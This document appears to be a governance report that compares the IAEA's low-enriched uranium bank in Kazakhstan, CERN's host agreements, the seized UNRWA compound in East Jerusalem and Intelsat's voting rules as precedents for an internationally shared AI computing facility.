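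Article IV of the Kazakh agreement makes the IAEA's property "not subject to search, requisition, confiscation, expropriation or any other form of interference", in the translation published with the Republic of Kazakhstan's *On the ratification of the Agreement between the Government of the Republic* (2016). This immunity covers action by the government, parliament and the courts. French courts froze the loan repayments due to Iran because the loan had served a commercial purpose, but the Kazakh agreement has no such exception for commercial property. The agency's French version, *Accord entre l'Agence internationale de l'énergie atomique et le gouvernement* (2017), contains the same immunity.

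The bank is also inviolable, so nobody may enter without the consent of the IAEA's director general. Article IV nevertheless makes exceptions for:

- Kazakh inspectors checking safety, security and the accounting of nuclear material;
- the warehouse company doing its agreed work;
- Kazakh authorities responding to an emergency, a danger or the threat of one.

The text lets the plant's staff in for routine work as well as in emergencies, though Rauf mentions only the emergency exception. The people who enter most often are probably Kazakh. The company must record each visit and report it to the IAEA, which may put its own locks and seals on the uranium and install monitoring equipment.

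The emergency exception is hard to avoid, because firefighters cannot wait for the IAEA's permission to enter. But the agreement does not say who decides whether a threat exists, so a government that wanted to enter could claim one. The IAEA could take the dispute to three arbitrators, and if Kazakhstan refused to appoint one, the president of the International Court of Justice could do so. Unlike the Treaty of Almelo, the Kazakh agreement does not let a government stop arbitration on security grounds. However, each delayed appointment could add six months, and the arbitrators could not force open a warehouse guarded by Kazakh police.

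### What Kazakhstan could gain by seizing it

The uranium would not be useful to Kazakhstan for long without help from abroad, because the country has no enrichment plant and no nuclear power station in operation. Kazakhstan could sell the stolen fuel, but it is the world's largest producer of natural uranium, and the sale would bring in little compared with the damage to its uranium exports.

The stock would be far more dangerous in a country with centrifuges. By Holdren's figures, 61 tonnes of uranium enriched to 5% could yield about 3 tonnes of weapons-grade uranium, enough for some 60 gun-type bombs. The further enrichment would take about 180,000 separative work units. Choosing a host without centrifuges therefore protects the bank at least as much as the immunity clause does.

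Kazakhstan also let the United States fly out a large stock of weapons-grade uranium more than 30 years ago. In 2026 it offered to take Iran's enriched uranium as part of a peace deal, according to Chapple's *Project Sapphire*.

A similar store of model weights would need much stronger protection, because uranium in a cylinder still has to go through several factories before anyone can use it.

### Getting the uranium out

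Under Article II, Kazakhstan may not "create any obstacles or impose any restrictions" when the IAEA stores or moves the bank's property. Article VI exempts the uranium from export bans. The IAEA must give Kazakhstan at least 90 days' notice of what it intends to move and at least 30 days' notice of the route and means of transport. This notice helps customs and safety officials plan, but it would also give a host that wanted to keep the uranium three months to prepare.

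The agreement also covers moving the bank abroad permanently. Either side can end the agreement on a year's notice if the other commits a serious breach. Kazakhstan must pay for the move if it caused the breach, and otherwise the IAEA pays. The rules needed to wind up the bank stay in force until the work is done.

The agreement runs for ten years and renews for another ten unless one side gives notice at least a year before the term ends. The current term ends in January 2027, so the deadline for notice passed in January 2026. Neither side is known to have given notice.

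Kazakhstan's consent is not enough to get the uranium to a customer, because the country has no ocean port. The railway to St Petersburg runs several thousand kilometres and crosses Russia. The IAEA's board therefore approved a transit agreement with Russia at the same meeting as the host agreement, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA approves 'fuel bank' agreements*. Russia promised not to interfere with the uranium, restrict it or tax it. The transit agreement has no end date, but the IAEA must tell Russia at once if the host agreement ends or temporarily lapses, according to FAOLEX, a UN database of laws.

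China later signed its own transit agreement, as World Nuclear News' *Chinese transit assured for LEU Bank* reported, so the IAEA can in principle route shipments around Russia. But if both countries refused to let a shipment through, the IAEA would own uranium that it could not easily deliver.

Russia, a supplier country, also had a part in every delivery to the bank, even though the bank was meant to protect customers from political interference. The French company Orano supplied 32 cylinders, which travelled for about four weeks by lorry to a French port, by ship to Russia and by train to Kazakhstan. Kazatomprom supplied the other 28, which held uranium enriched by Russia.

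### When the bank opened

Sources date the bank's start to 2015, 2017 or 2019 because they refer to different events. Kazakhstan and the IAEA signed the host agreement in August 2015 and opened the building, still empty, in August 2017. The first uranium arrived on 17 October 2019, and the IAEA's acting head then declared the bank "established and operational", according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA fuel bank receives first delivery of uranium*. The bank has therefore been able to supply fuel since that month, five years later than its founders had planned. A second shipment completed the stock on 10 December, as the IAEA (2019) announced.

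### Conditions for a withdrawal

A country can ask for uranium only as a last resort. The IAEA sets five conditions:

- exceptional circumstances have disrupted the fuel supply to a nuclear power station;
- the country cannot get uranium on the market, from another government or in any other way;
- the IAEA's latest inspection report found that the country had not diverted any declared nuclear material;
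- the IAEA's board is not considering any problem with inspections in that country;
- the country has a comprehensive safeguards agreement, under which the IAEA inspects all its nuclear material, and the agreement covers the uranium from the bank.

The director general decides whether a request qualifies and keeps the board informed. The board approved the conditions in advance, so its members do not vote on each customer. They still have some influence, because a country is ineligible if a dispute about its inspections is before the board.

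An earlier draft of the rule did not require a comprehensive safeguards agreement, so countries outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty could have used the bank (Carnegie Endowment, 2009). The final rule is stricter and excludes India, Israel and Pakistan.

The customer pays the full cost of replacing the uranium and becomes responsible for it when it leaves the bank. The customer may use the uranium only as power reactor fuel and, unless the IAEA agrees otherwise, only at the power station that lost its supply. It needs the IAEA's permission to enrich the uranium further, reprocess it or pass it on. If the customer breaks these rules, the IAEA's board can report it to the UN Security Council.

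The two reserves differ mainly in who owns the uranium:

| | Russian reserve at Angarsk | IAEA bank at Oskemen |
|---|---|---|
| Owner in storage | Russia | IAEA |
| Host state | Russia | Kazakhstan |
| Stock | 120 tonnes | 90 tonnes |
| Available since | February 2011 | October 2019 |
| Route to the customer | Through St Petersburg | Through Russia or China |

Nobody seems to have drawn on the IAEA bank. The agency's page about the bank still listed a stock of 90 tonnes in 2025, and no withdrawal has come to light. The bank may still be useful, because an insurance fund can reassure people without paying out. But without a withdrawal, nobody has tested whether the IAEA could get the uranium out during a political crisis.

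The bank would solve only part of the problem. Reactors cannot use the uranium hexafluoride it holds until a factory turns it into fuel assemblies made for that type of reactor. A country in a dispute with the only suitable factory would still have no fuel. The bank's stock is also small, and all of it would fuel the nine Ukrainian reactors outside Russian occupation for only about four months.

### Why countries without enrichment were suspicious

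Many countries that bought their fuel abroad feared that a fuel-supply guarantee would become a reason to deny them enrichment. Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy, and they read it as covering enrichment. Several proposals, including the guarantee suggested by the IAEA group, asked customers to give up enrichment. Most of the governments making the proposals had enrichment plants or close ties to companies that did, and they would have kept those plants while discouraging new competitors.

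Some supplier countries and the IAEA's staff also disagreed about who would control the uranium after the agency had bought it. Suppliers often attach conditions to exported uranium, known as flags, which let them refuse its transfer to a third country. Some wanted to keep these rights over the bank's stock. The staff objected because a country cut off by its supplier would gain little from a bank that needed the same supplier's consent. ElBaradei said in 2009 that the agency would not buy uranium with conditions that defeated the bank's purpose. But the model contract for customers still requires that the IAEA be able to meet its obligations to the countries where the uranium came from, which leaves some doubt about whether a supplier could block a transfer.

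Suppliers replied that the schemes were voluntary and took away no rights. When the IAEA's board approved the bank in 2010, the board and member states stressed that it would not limit countries' choices about their own fuel cycles. Suppliers could also point out that the market worked well and that a national enrichment plant was an expensive way to secure fuel for a few reactors. The bank would be a backup, too small to disturb trade. Rauf puts its stock at three reactor refuellings, while the market supplied more than 380 a year.

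The reply deals with the legal objection, since no customer has to renounce enrichment to use the bank. It is less convincing about political pressure. Rauf judges the bank's conditions to be stricter than any national export controls. A country that meets them can usually find a willing seller, as Ukraine did, but one under IAEA investigation cannot use the bank at all, which ruled out Iran, the country whose enrichment worried suppliers most.

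Suppliers want this exclusion because it keeps them from providing fuel to a government that may be hiding a weapons programme. But it also makes the bank a poor substitute for a national plant for any government that expects to quarrel with the IAEA's board. The bank is more useful to countries that have little interest in enrichment anyway. The United Arab Emirates, one of its donors, renounced enrichment in a 2009 agreement with the United States, ten years before the bank received its first uranium.

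## What protects CERN from its host states?

The immunity that Kazakhstan granted to the IAEA's fuel bank follows a common pattern for international organisations. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, has relied on similar promises from its hosts since the 1950s. Its main machine, the Large Hadron Collider, collides particles in a 27-kilometre ring beneath the French-Swiss border. Neither France nor Switzerland has tried to take over the laboratory. The host agreements have helped CERN in its everyday dealings with the two governments, but they leave each government free to act on security grounds. The low value of a seized physics laboratory has probably protected CERN more than the agreements have.

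### One state, one vote

Twelve European states signed CERN's founding treaty in July 1953. Monteil (1966) explained in a report to the French Senate that no European country could afford to match American and Soviet research in basic physics on its own.

Under CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953), each member may send two delegates to the governing Council but has only one vote. Members contribute to the budget in proportion to their national income. The Council resets these shares every three years and can cap a large member's share or reduce a poor member's.

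Members' votes are therefore not proportional to their payments. In 2018 Germany paid 20.5% of the contributions, Britain 15.8%, France 14.1% and Switzerland 4%, according to Saury's report to the French Senate (2018). The three largest payers provided about half the money and had three of the 22 votes. When the French Senate discussed a tax agreement with CERN in 2015, one senator pointed out that France had no more weight in the Council than any other member.

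The majority required depends on the decision:

| Decision | Votes needed |
|---|---|
| Ordinary matters | More than half of the members voting |
| Budget | Two-thirds of the members voting |
| New programmes, the scale of contributions, choice or dismissal of the director-general | Two-thirds of all members |
| Expelling a member that has not met its obligations | Two-thirds of all members |
| Admitting a new member | All members |
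| Amending the Convention | Written acceptance by all members |

With all 22 members voting, 15 could pass a budget and eight could block one. Germany, Britain and France together had too few votes to block one. Their strongest protection was the right to leave. A member's withdrawal takes effect at the end of the financial year after the one in which it gives notice, unless the Council has set a minimum period for a programme the member has joined. A member that stops paying loses its vote once it owes more than two years' contributions, though the Council can let it keep its vote if the cause is beyond its control.

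The Convention also limits what anyone could gain from controlling the laboratory. CERN "shall have no concern with work for military requirements", and it must publish its results or otherwise make them generally available. A member could not keep the research to itself, because its rivals would have access to the same results. The military ban applies only to CERN, so a member government may still use the published physics in its own weapons work.

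CERN's staff may not take instructions from any government. This rule matters most for the host states, because they can most easily put pressure on people who live and work on their territory. In 2018 about 1,000 of CERN's 2,500 employees were French.

### A site in two countries

CERN began on 40 hectares of Swiss land at Meyrin, beside the French border. By the 1960s it needed room for new machines, which for technical reasons had to be next to the existing ones, so it had to build in France. In 1965 France agreed to lease CERN another 40 hectares, and in 1971 it promised 411 more for a larger accelerator. Both hosts provide the land free of charge, according to slides by CERN's legal counsel, Gröniger-Voss (2007).

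By 2018, 83% of CERN's 625 hectares were in France. The border divides the original Meyrin site almost exactly in half, and most of the researchers and nearly all the administration still work there.

France and Switzerland divided authority over the site in a treaty of their own, the Swiss Federal Council's *Convention entre le Conseil fédéral de la Confédération suisse et le Gouvernement* (1965). Each country's law applies on its own side of the border, and normally only its own officials may act there. In an emergency, police investigating an offence on one side may cross to the other to arrest a suspect and seize evidence, but they must hand both over to the local police and may use their weapons only in self-defence.

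The same emergency rules apply when CERN's director-general asks either country's police to protect the site or keep order. In theory, the director-general could call French police to the Swiss half, or Swiss police to the French half. That might help against intruders, but a few officers with orders to shoot only in self-defence could not hold the site against the other host's army.

### What the hosts promised

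Switzerland signed its host agreement with CERN in June 1955. Article 3 of the Swiss Federal Council's *Accord entre le Conseil Fédéral Suisse et l’Organisation Européenne pour la Recherche* (1955) makes CERN's land and premises inviolable. No Swiss official may enter without the express consent of the director-general or an authorised representative.

Article 6 makes CERN immune from every kind of legal action unless its Council, or someone the Council has appointed, formally waives the immunity. It also bars the authorities from searching, requisitioning, confiscating or expropriating CERN's property, wherever it is and whoever holds it. Like the fuel bank's agreement, the article has no exception for commercial assets.

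France made similar promises in 1965. According to Monteil's summary, CERN's premises are inviolable, its property is exempt from search and expropriation, and French courts have no jurisdiction over it unless it expressly agrees. CERN must not let anyone wanted by the courts take refuge on the site. France also agreed to protect the site and keep order there, whereas the Swiss agreement has no article on a duty to protect. This duty helps against protesters or thieves, but it doesn't protect CERN from France itself, because French police would carry it out.

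The agreements do not make all of CERN's land inviolable. When France revised its agreement in 1972, it limited inviolability to buildings, fenced land and underground installations, as Taittinger (1972) told the Senate. The Swiss Federal Council and CERN adopted the same interpretation in an exchange of letters the next year. In 2018 only about a third of the land was fenced. The most valuable equipment, the ring and its detectors, is underground and therefore still protected.

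### Inviolability and extraterritoriality

An embassy or international headquarters is legally the host's territory, and the host's law generally applies inside it. Inviolability restricts only how the host may enforce that law. Theft at CERN is still a crime under the host's law, for example, but the police need permission to enter. An extraterritorial site, like the one Germany proposed for an enrichment plant, would go further and remove some or all of the host's jurisdiction.

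Much local law still applies to CERN's everyday operations. Firms that work on both the French and Swiss parts of the site follow the employment rules of the country where they are expected to do most of the work. The two hosts also share responsibility for checking radiation safety, under an agreement described in ASN's *France signs a tripartite agreement with CERN and Switzerland* (2010).

Immunity belongs to the organisation, not to its staff personally. Under the Swiss agreement, the director-general must lift an employee's immunity when it obstructs justice and CERN can do without it. CERN must also provide a way to settle disputes over its contracts, because the other party cannot simply sue.

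Emergencies are one exception to the rule on consent. The *Agreement between the Swiss Federal Council, the Government of the French Republic* (2016), published in English by the United Nations, lets a host's rescue services enter on their own initiative after a fire or serious accident that needs immediate action and threatens people or the host's security. The director-general is then presumed to have consented. CERN normally commands the operation, but a host takes command if it considers its own security in danger.

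The exception for national security is broader. Article 26 of the Swiss agreement preserves Switzerland's right to take all useful precautions for its security, and Article XXII of the French agreement does the same for France. In their 1965 treaty, the two states agreed that their civil or military authorities would take whatever measures they judged necessary. Switzerland must contact CERN as quickly as circumstances allow to agree on how to protect CERN's interests, but it does not have to wait for approval. A government that wanted to occupy the site could call the occupation a security measure.

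CERN could challenge that claim. The Swiss agreement provides for a permanent three-member tribunal, in which each side chooses one member and those two choose the president. Under the Convention, another member state could take France or Switzerland to the International Court of Justice if the Council failed to settle the dispute. The host could not stop either case by citing security, but the tribunal and the Court, like the fuel bank's arbitrators, could not remove a host that had already taken control.

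A host can also lawfully end its agreement with CERN, as CERN can, by giving two years' notice. In the Swiss case, talks on a revision must fail first. If the members then dissolved CERN, Switzerland would have to wind it up and share any surplus among them according to what they had paid. The members could divide the money and perhaps some equipment, but they could not move the tunnels.

### A quarrel over property tax

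The most serious dispute in the French parliamentary records on CERN concerned tax. In 1983 the French tax authorities told CERN that its pension fund would not have to pay transfer duty when it bought property in France. They reversed this position in 1991, after the fund became a separate legal entity. In 1997 an international labour tribunal decided that the fund was legally part of CERN, which left both sides unsure what the fund owed.

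CERN had bought 16 properties without paying the duty. The dispute worsened in 2008, when it bought two buildings in Paris and did not pay the €1.2 million due on them. The other member governments had little reason to get involved, and no court forced a solution. In 2013 CERN agreed to pay, France agreed to offset the cost with a contribution, and the two sides defined which future purchases would be exempt. Pintat told the Senate that France wanted to avoid damaging its image as a host of international organisations.

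A written agreement and France's concern for its reputation were enough to settle a dispute of this size. France had about a million euros at stake and could expect other organisations to notice how it treated CERN. The settlement is poor evidence of how a host would behave if it thought its security depended on the site.

### The UN compound in East Jerusalem

A harder test came in East Jerusalem, where UNRWA, the UN agency for Palestinian refugees, had a large compound. Israel captured the area in 1967 and claims it as its own territory, while the UN regards it as occupied. Israel is therefore not an ordinary host state, but its police control the streets around the compound. It is also a party to the 1946 Convention on the Privileges and Immunities of the United Nations, which makes UN premises inviolable and protects UN property from search, confiscation and expropriation, much as the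 Swiss agreement does for CERN.

Israel accused UNRWA of employing many members of Hamas. The UN dismissed nine employees who it said might have taken part in the attack of 7 October 2023. In October 2024 the Israeli parliament banned the agency from operating on what Israel considers its territory. UNRWA's staff left the compound before the ban took effect at the end of January 2025, but the UN insisted that the site was still its property and inviolable.

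On 22 October 2025 the International Court of Justice gave an opinion requested by the UN General Assembly. It advised that Israel must respect the UN's privileges and immunities in the occupied territory, including those of UNRWA. It also found that Israel had not substantiated its claim that a significant part of the agency's staff belonged to Hamas. The opinion was not binding, and Israel rejected it.

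Less than seven weeks later, on 8 December, Israeli police and city officials forced their way into the compound. They removed furniture and computer equipment and replaced the UN flag with an Israeli one. The city said it was collecting unpaid property tax, although the 1946 treaty exempts the UN from direct taxes. In January 2026 Israeli bulldozers demolished buildings on the site. The government argued that the land belonged to Israel and that UNRWA no longer worked there.

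The UN had several remedies, but none saved the buildings. It protested, obtained the court's opinion and won the General Assembly's support. In early January, Secretary-General António Guterres warned the Israeli prime minister that the UN might take the dispute back to the court. The 1946 treaty has a special procedure for this, and its parties agree in advance to accept the court's opinion as decisive. The demolition began less than two weeks after the warning. Only the Security Council could have ordered sanctions that bound every state, and the United States, Israel's closest ally, has a veto there.

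The Israeli government wanted to get rid of UNRWA, not to run its offices. A facility can therefore be at risk even when it contains nothing the host could use, if the host sees the organisation as a threat. CERN has never been in that position. Its hosts are also members and helped write its rules.

The opinion may still have some value, since it gives other governments a legal basis for demanding compensation or refusing to recognise what Israel did. But the case supports the IAEA expert group's advice to have procedures ready for a breach, because a court can do no more than rule in the other members' favour.

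### The break with Russia

CERN has had less trouble excluding Russia than the UN had keeping its compound. Russia was an observer with no vote in the Council, and was never a member. Its scientists worked at CERN under a cooperation agreement, and its institutes helped build the collider's detectors.

After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the CERN Council suspended Russia's observer status and stopped new projects with Russian institutions. It later decided not to renew CERN's cooperation agreement with Russia, which expired on 30 November 2024. Several hundred scientists linked to Russian institutes lost their access. CERN kept a separate agreement with the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research in Dubna, an international organisation that Russia hosts and largely funds. Ukraine objected to this.

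The break took almost three years because the Council let the agreement expire, which gave the experiments time to replace Russian staff and money. Russia could do little to resist because the collider was in France and Switzerland, and the detector parts Russian institutes had supplied were already installed there. Russian physicists could take home their experience and the published results, which CERN would have shared anyway.

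Russia would have been harder to exclude if it had been a full member. The Council could then have expelled it by a two-thirds vote of all members, but only for failing to meet its obligations under the Convention, and invading another country is not obviously such a failure. Expelling a host would achieve even less, since France, for example, would lose its vote but keep most of the site.

### Why nobody has seized the laboratory

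The host agreements give CERN some protection. Without them, it would have faced local taxes, lawsuits and immigration rules, any of which a host could have used to put pressure on it. The agreements also make it clear when a host has broken its obligations. But their security clauses would give a determined government an excuse to interfere, and the East Jerusalem case suggests that even a clear breach can go unpunished.

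CERN's position across the French-Swiss border is a weaker explanation for its safety than it first appears. CERN was entirely in Switzerland for its first decade, and the Swiss did not seize it then. France became a host because the laboratory needed space, not because the other members wanted a safeguard. The border may still help now, because a host that seized its own side would have only part of the collider's ring and could not run it. That host would also be in a dispute with the neighbour whose consent it needed to use the rest.

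CERN was safe in both periods because a host state had little to gain by seizing it. CERN publishes its results, so there is no secret to capture, and its machines do not produce a stock of weapons material. About 12,000 visiting scientists used the laboratory in 2018, close to half the world's particle physicists, and many of them would presumably leave after a seizure. The host would also have to pay the whole budget, which was about €1.1 billion in 2018, when France contributed about €140 million. For France, seizure would also have put at risk the wages, pensions and contracts from CERN, which its government estimated brought the French economy about €500 million a year.

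CERN has had both legal protection and little worth seizing throughout its history, so nobody can completely separate the effects of the two. The comparison with enrichment favours the explanation that CERN has little worth seizing, because the IAEA expert group knew of the same legal tools and still listed breakout among the risks of a shared enrichment plant.

CERN's openness made it unattractive to seize, and a "CERN for AI" that kept its model weights secret would lose that protection. If a shared AI cluster published its weights, a host could gain little from seizing a copy, though it would still gain the chips. Dividing a secret cluster between two hosts would not fully replace the protection of openness, because half of the chips could still run a model, whereas half of a particle accelerator is useless.

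## How did Intelsat keep its largest member from deciding alone?

Intelsat was founded in 1964 to run satellites for international telephone calls and television. It gave the biggest investors the most votes, whereas CERN gives every member one vote, which lets smaller members outvote the biggest funders. The United States began with 61% of Intelsat's votes and could settle ordinary business alone, but it needed allied votes for the most important decisions. A new agreement in 1973 capped its votes at 40% and also took the number of members into account, so the United States could neither pass nor block a board decision by itself.

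### Why the United States shared the system

The United States had the money and technology to build the satellites alone. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) traces the American decision to share them to the Cold War. In April 1961 the Soviet Union put the first person in space, and two days later President Kennedy asked aides how the United States could win the space race. The country was ahead in communications satellites, so a global network offered a quick victory. The network would also bring American television and telephone links to developing countries, and sharing it would make better propaganda than imposing it.

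The likely alternative to Intelsat was a private monopoly. AT&T, which carried almost all international calls from the United States, told regulators in 1960 that it planned its own satellite system. It was working on medium-altitude satellites, which move across the sky, so the system would need many of them and expensive ground stations. AT&T also had little commercial reason to serve poor countries. The US government preferred satellites in a much higher orbit, where they stay above one point on the equator and work with simpler ground stations. The armed forces also wanted simple stations, which they could move to wherever troops were deployed.

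But the United States could not have built the whole network alone. Each country had to build an earth station to send and receive signals, or let an American firm build one. Governments also had to agree on satellite radio frequencies in an international body where each country had one vote.

European governments considered threatening to build a rival system but lacked the technology, so they negotiated as a bloc instead. The United States insisted on bringing Canada, Japan and Australia into the talks as a counterweight. It kept the UN and developing countries out because it expected them to demand equal votes and feared that the Soviet Union would cause delays.

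The governments signed an interim agreement in August 1964, only two years after Congress approved the project. The Europeans accepted American dominance in return for a promise to negotiate permanent terms later. Both sides expected that by then better technology would put Europe in a stronger position.

### COMSAT as member and manager

The American member of Intelsat was a company, the Communications Satellite Corporation (COMSAT), which Congress had provided for in a 1962 law. It began as a privately owned corporation on 1 February 1963, according to COMSAT (1978). Telecommunications companies held half its shares and the general public held the other half. The president of the United States appointed three of its 15 directors.

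The *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (UK Treaty Series, 1966) let each government invest directly or name a telecommunications body to do so. The United States named COMSAT, which therefore cast the American votes. The agreement also made COMSAT the manager of the system. COMSAT drew up the budgets, recommended the type of satellite, chose contractors, operated the satellites and received the other members' contributions.

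COMSAT also acted for Intelsat in all the standard agreements that allotted satellite capacity to users, according to the *Statements of Committee II of the Plenipotentiary Conference on Definitive Arrangements* (1969).

A committee of the members supervised COMSAT, but COMSAT held most of the votes in it. Some decisions, including COMSAT's fee as manager, still needed votes from other members. COMSAT also needed the committee's approval for contracts above $500,000 and had to give any representative the information needed to do the job. Technicians nominated by the members helped assess satellite designs.

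Intelsat's members shared know-how more freely than Urenco's do. Under the UK Treaty Series text, any member could use inventions from jointly funded contracts royalty-free, but only for Intelsat's own satellites. The rule did not cover rockets, which can also carry nuclear warheads, so US allies could learn to build satellites but would still need the United States to launch them.

### Who could block whom in 1964

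Each member's votes equalled its percentage share of the investment, which the founders based on forecasts of international telephone traffic. The United States made the most calls, and its long domestic routes, such as those to Hawaii, also counted. The 19 founding members had these votes:

| Members | Votes |
|---|---|
| United States | 61.0 |
| 15 European states | 30.5 |
| Canada, Australia and Japan | 8.5 |

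Britain had the largest European share, with 8.4 votes, and France and West Germany had 6.1 each. A member with less than 1.5 votes could sit on the committee only by sharing a representative with others.

The committee had to try for unanimity. If it failed, a majority of the votes cast decided ordinary matters, and the United States had that majority on its own. The other members could try to block it by staying away, because a meeting was valid only if members other than the United States with at least 8.5 votes attended. But a European boycott would have failed if Canada, Australia and Japan had attended, since together they had exactly 8.5 votes.

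Fourteen kinds of decision needed at least 12.5 votes more than the largest member held, which came to 73.5 votes at the start. They included the type of satellite, the main parts of the budget, large contracts, launches, prices, the terms for new members and COMSAT's fee. For four of the fourteen, the margin fell to 8.5 if the committee had not agreed within 60 days, so 69.5 votes were enough.

| Members in favour | Their votes | Ordinary matters | Fourteen important matters | Four of them after 60 days |
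|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States alone | 61.0 | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| United States, Canada, Australia and Japan | 69.5 | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| United States and Europe | 91.5 | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Everyone except the United States | 39.0 | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The United States could therefore block any decision alone. Its allies had to combine more than 26.5 votes to block one of the fourteen matters. Britain, France and West Germany had only 20.6 between them, so they also needed the votes of other European members.

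After 60 days, even a united Europe could no longer block the four matters if everyone else agreed. But to outvote Europe, the United States needed Canada, Australia and Japan to all vote with it, so Japan could use its two votes to stop a decision that a united Europe opposed.

The four matters were the type of satellite, budget categories, individual contracts, and launches. A long dispute over any of them could have kept the satellites on the ground. The lower margin applied only to the work of getting the first global system running, and it never applied to the other ten matters, such as prices and COMSAT's fee. Europe could therefore bargain indefinitely over how the members shared costs and benefits, but it could delay the first satellites by only two months.

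The committee made most of its decisions unanimously, according to Forethought. The voting rules may still have had an effect, since members could work out who would win a vote before deciding whether to compromise.

### What new members did to the balance

Forethought gives inconsistent figures for the American share, which it says started at 60.1% and could never fall below 50.5%. New members could together take up to 17% of the votes, and the founders' shares shrank in proportion, so each founder kept at least 83% of its original share. A founder that started with 60.1% could therefore fall to 49.9%, too little to decide ordinary matters alone.

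The agreement lists the United States' share as 61.0%, so its minimum share was 50.6%. The figure of 60.1% may come from swapping two digits. The United States' share could have fallen below 50.6% only if it chose to let that happen, for example by letting others pay its part of any costs beyond the first $200 million.

Europe was less secure because its share shrank as new members joined, while the margins of 12.5 and 8.5 votes stayed the same. If new members took their full 17%, Europe would have only 25.3 votes, and the United States could get the 12.5 extra votes it needed from the newcomers alone. Europe would lose its veto over the fourteen matters once newcomers held about 4.4%, if they voted with the United States, Canada, Australia and Japan.

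A fixed margin therefore protects a group of members only while the membership stays roughly the same. A consortium that expects to grow could instead require a share of the votes held by members other than the largest. In 1964, the 12.5-vote margin was about a third of those votes. If the founders had required a third rather than a fixed number, the United States would have needed about 16 votes from other members at full enlargement.

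### The 1973 agreement

Negotiations on permanent terms began in 1969. The result, published in the United Nations Treaty Series' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT* (1981), came into force on 12 February 1973. It divided decisions among three bodies:

| Body | Members | Votes | Main powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assembly of Parties | Governments | One each, with two-thirds needed on matters of substance | General policy, amendments, expulsion of a state |
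| Meeting of Signatories | The governments or telecommunications bodies that invested | One each, with two-thirds needed on matters of substance | General rules on prices and access |
| Board of Governors | About 20 governors for the larger investors, plus up to five for regional groups of smaller ones | Weighted by use of the satellites, with a cap of 40% | Satellites, contracts, budgets, prices |

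Forethought describes votes in the Meeting of Signatories as weighted by use, but the treaty gives each signatory one vote.

The board made most of the decisions that involved money. No governor could cast more than 40% of its votes, and the other governors shared any excess equally. If one of 21 governors represented half of all use, that governor would have 40% of the votes instead of 50%, and the other 20 would gain half a percentage point each. The cap applied only to votes, so a member with half the use still had to provide half the capital.

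The cap alone would have left the United States with a veto. The board could approve a substantive proposal if at least four governors with two-thirds of the votes supported it. If the United States cast 40% against, the rest could reach only 60%. The treaty therefore also let the board approve a proposal if all but three of the governors supported it, however few votes they had.

A member with 40% of the votes now needed at least three other governors on its side to pass or block a proposal. To pass one, it also needed those governors to hold at least another 26.7% of the votes. Small members were limited too, because four governors could block a proposal only if they held more than a third of the votes between them.

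The rules for amending the treaty were similar. An amendment approved by the Assembly took effect if two-thirds of the member states ratified it and those states held two-thirds of the investment, or if 85% of the states ratified it, whatever they had invested. It then bound every state that stayed in Intelsat, including those that had voted against it. By contrast, the Almelo treaty behind Urenco can change only if all three governments agree.

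A state that disliked an amendment could leave on three months' notice. It lost its votes as soon as it gave notice, so it could not obstruct the others before it left. The Republic of China (Taiwan) left on these terms in 1976.

The treaty also ended COMSAT's double role, but gradually. COMSAT could stay on as a contractor for six years, until February 1979. A director general, appointed by the board and confirmed by the Assembly, had to take over by the end of 1976 and supervise COMSAT. This gave Intelsat time to build its own staff before it lost COMSAT as its manager.

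Forethought argues that the United States had accepted from the start that it would lose control. It cared most about early decisions, especially which type of satellite to use, and made them while it still had the votes. A country that expected its technological lead to grow would have less reason to accept such a deal. That could be a problem for Forethought's proposed "Intelsat for AGI", which would also depend on American participation.

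### Rival systems and privatisation

Votes in Intelsat mattered only as long as members needed its satellites. In 1965 the American government banned the launch of other communications satellites from the United States. No other Western country could launch one at the time, so the ban protected Intelsat better than any promise by its members.

The 1973 treaty restricted rival systems much less than the Almelo treaty restricts rival enrichment plants. A member that wanted a separate international satellite system first had to consult the Assembly, to prevent technical interference and avoid "significant economic harm" to Intelsat. But the Assembly could only make recommendations, which it had to do within six months. Systems built solely for national security were exempt from this requirement.

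Members soon used this freedom. Canada launched a domestic communications satellite in 1972, and the United States followed in 1974. That same year, France and Germany launched a joint satellite on an American rocket. In 1979 Europe got its own rocket, Ariane, and no longer needed American permission to compete. The regional network Eutelsat launched its first satellite in 1983. In 1984 President Reagan allowed American companies to compete with Intelsat as well. From 1988, fibre-optic cables under the Atlantic took much of Intelsat's telephone traffic.

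The Soviet Union set up its own organisation, Intersputnik, in 1971. Its founding agreement promised cooperation based on the sovereignty and independence of states, but the network stayed small. Intelsat lost business mainly to its own members and to cables.

Intelsat had to charge every customer the same price for the same service. When competition forced it to cut prices on busy routes between rich countries, poorer countries got the lower prices too. Rich members had less reason to keep subsidising them after the Cold War, and Intelsat became a private company in 2001.

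A small intergovernmental body, ITSO, survived the sale. Its members still decide substantive matters by a two-thirds vote. ITSO's *Report of the DG on the Amended Article XII(c)(ii)* (2026) concerns protecting the orbital positions and radio frequencies that the states regard as their common heritage.

Intelsat's voting rules kept its largest member from deciding alone, but they could not make members keep using the system. A shared AI cluster could lose its members in the same way if they could get better computing elsewhere, and this would happen much sooner than it did at Intelsat.

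### Comparing the decision rules

An invented example makes it easier to compare voting rules. Five states own a facility. State A pays 55% of the cost, B pays 20%, C 12%, D 8% and E 5%. They could vote in any of these ways:

- **Unanimity:** all five must agree.
- **One state, one vote:** three of the five must agree.
- **Weighted vote:** votes match payments, and a proposal needs more than half of them.
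- **Double majority:** a proposal needs 60% of the weighted votes and the support of three states.
- **Double majority with an override:** the same, except that any four states can also pass a proposal whatever they pay. This is a small version of the rule for Intelsat's board.

Five states can divide between yes and no in 32 ways. The number of these in which a proposal passes gives a rough measure of how easily the group can act:

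| Rule | Who can act alone | Who can block | Ways to pass, out of 32 | Risk of deadlock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | Nobody | Any state | 1 | High |
| One state, one vote | Nobody | Any three states | 16 | Low |
| Weighted vote | A | A | 16 | Low |
| Double majority | Nobody | A, or any three states | 11 | Medium |
| Double majority with an override | Nobody | A and one other, or any three states | 12 | Medium |

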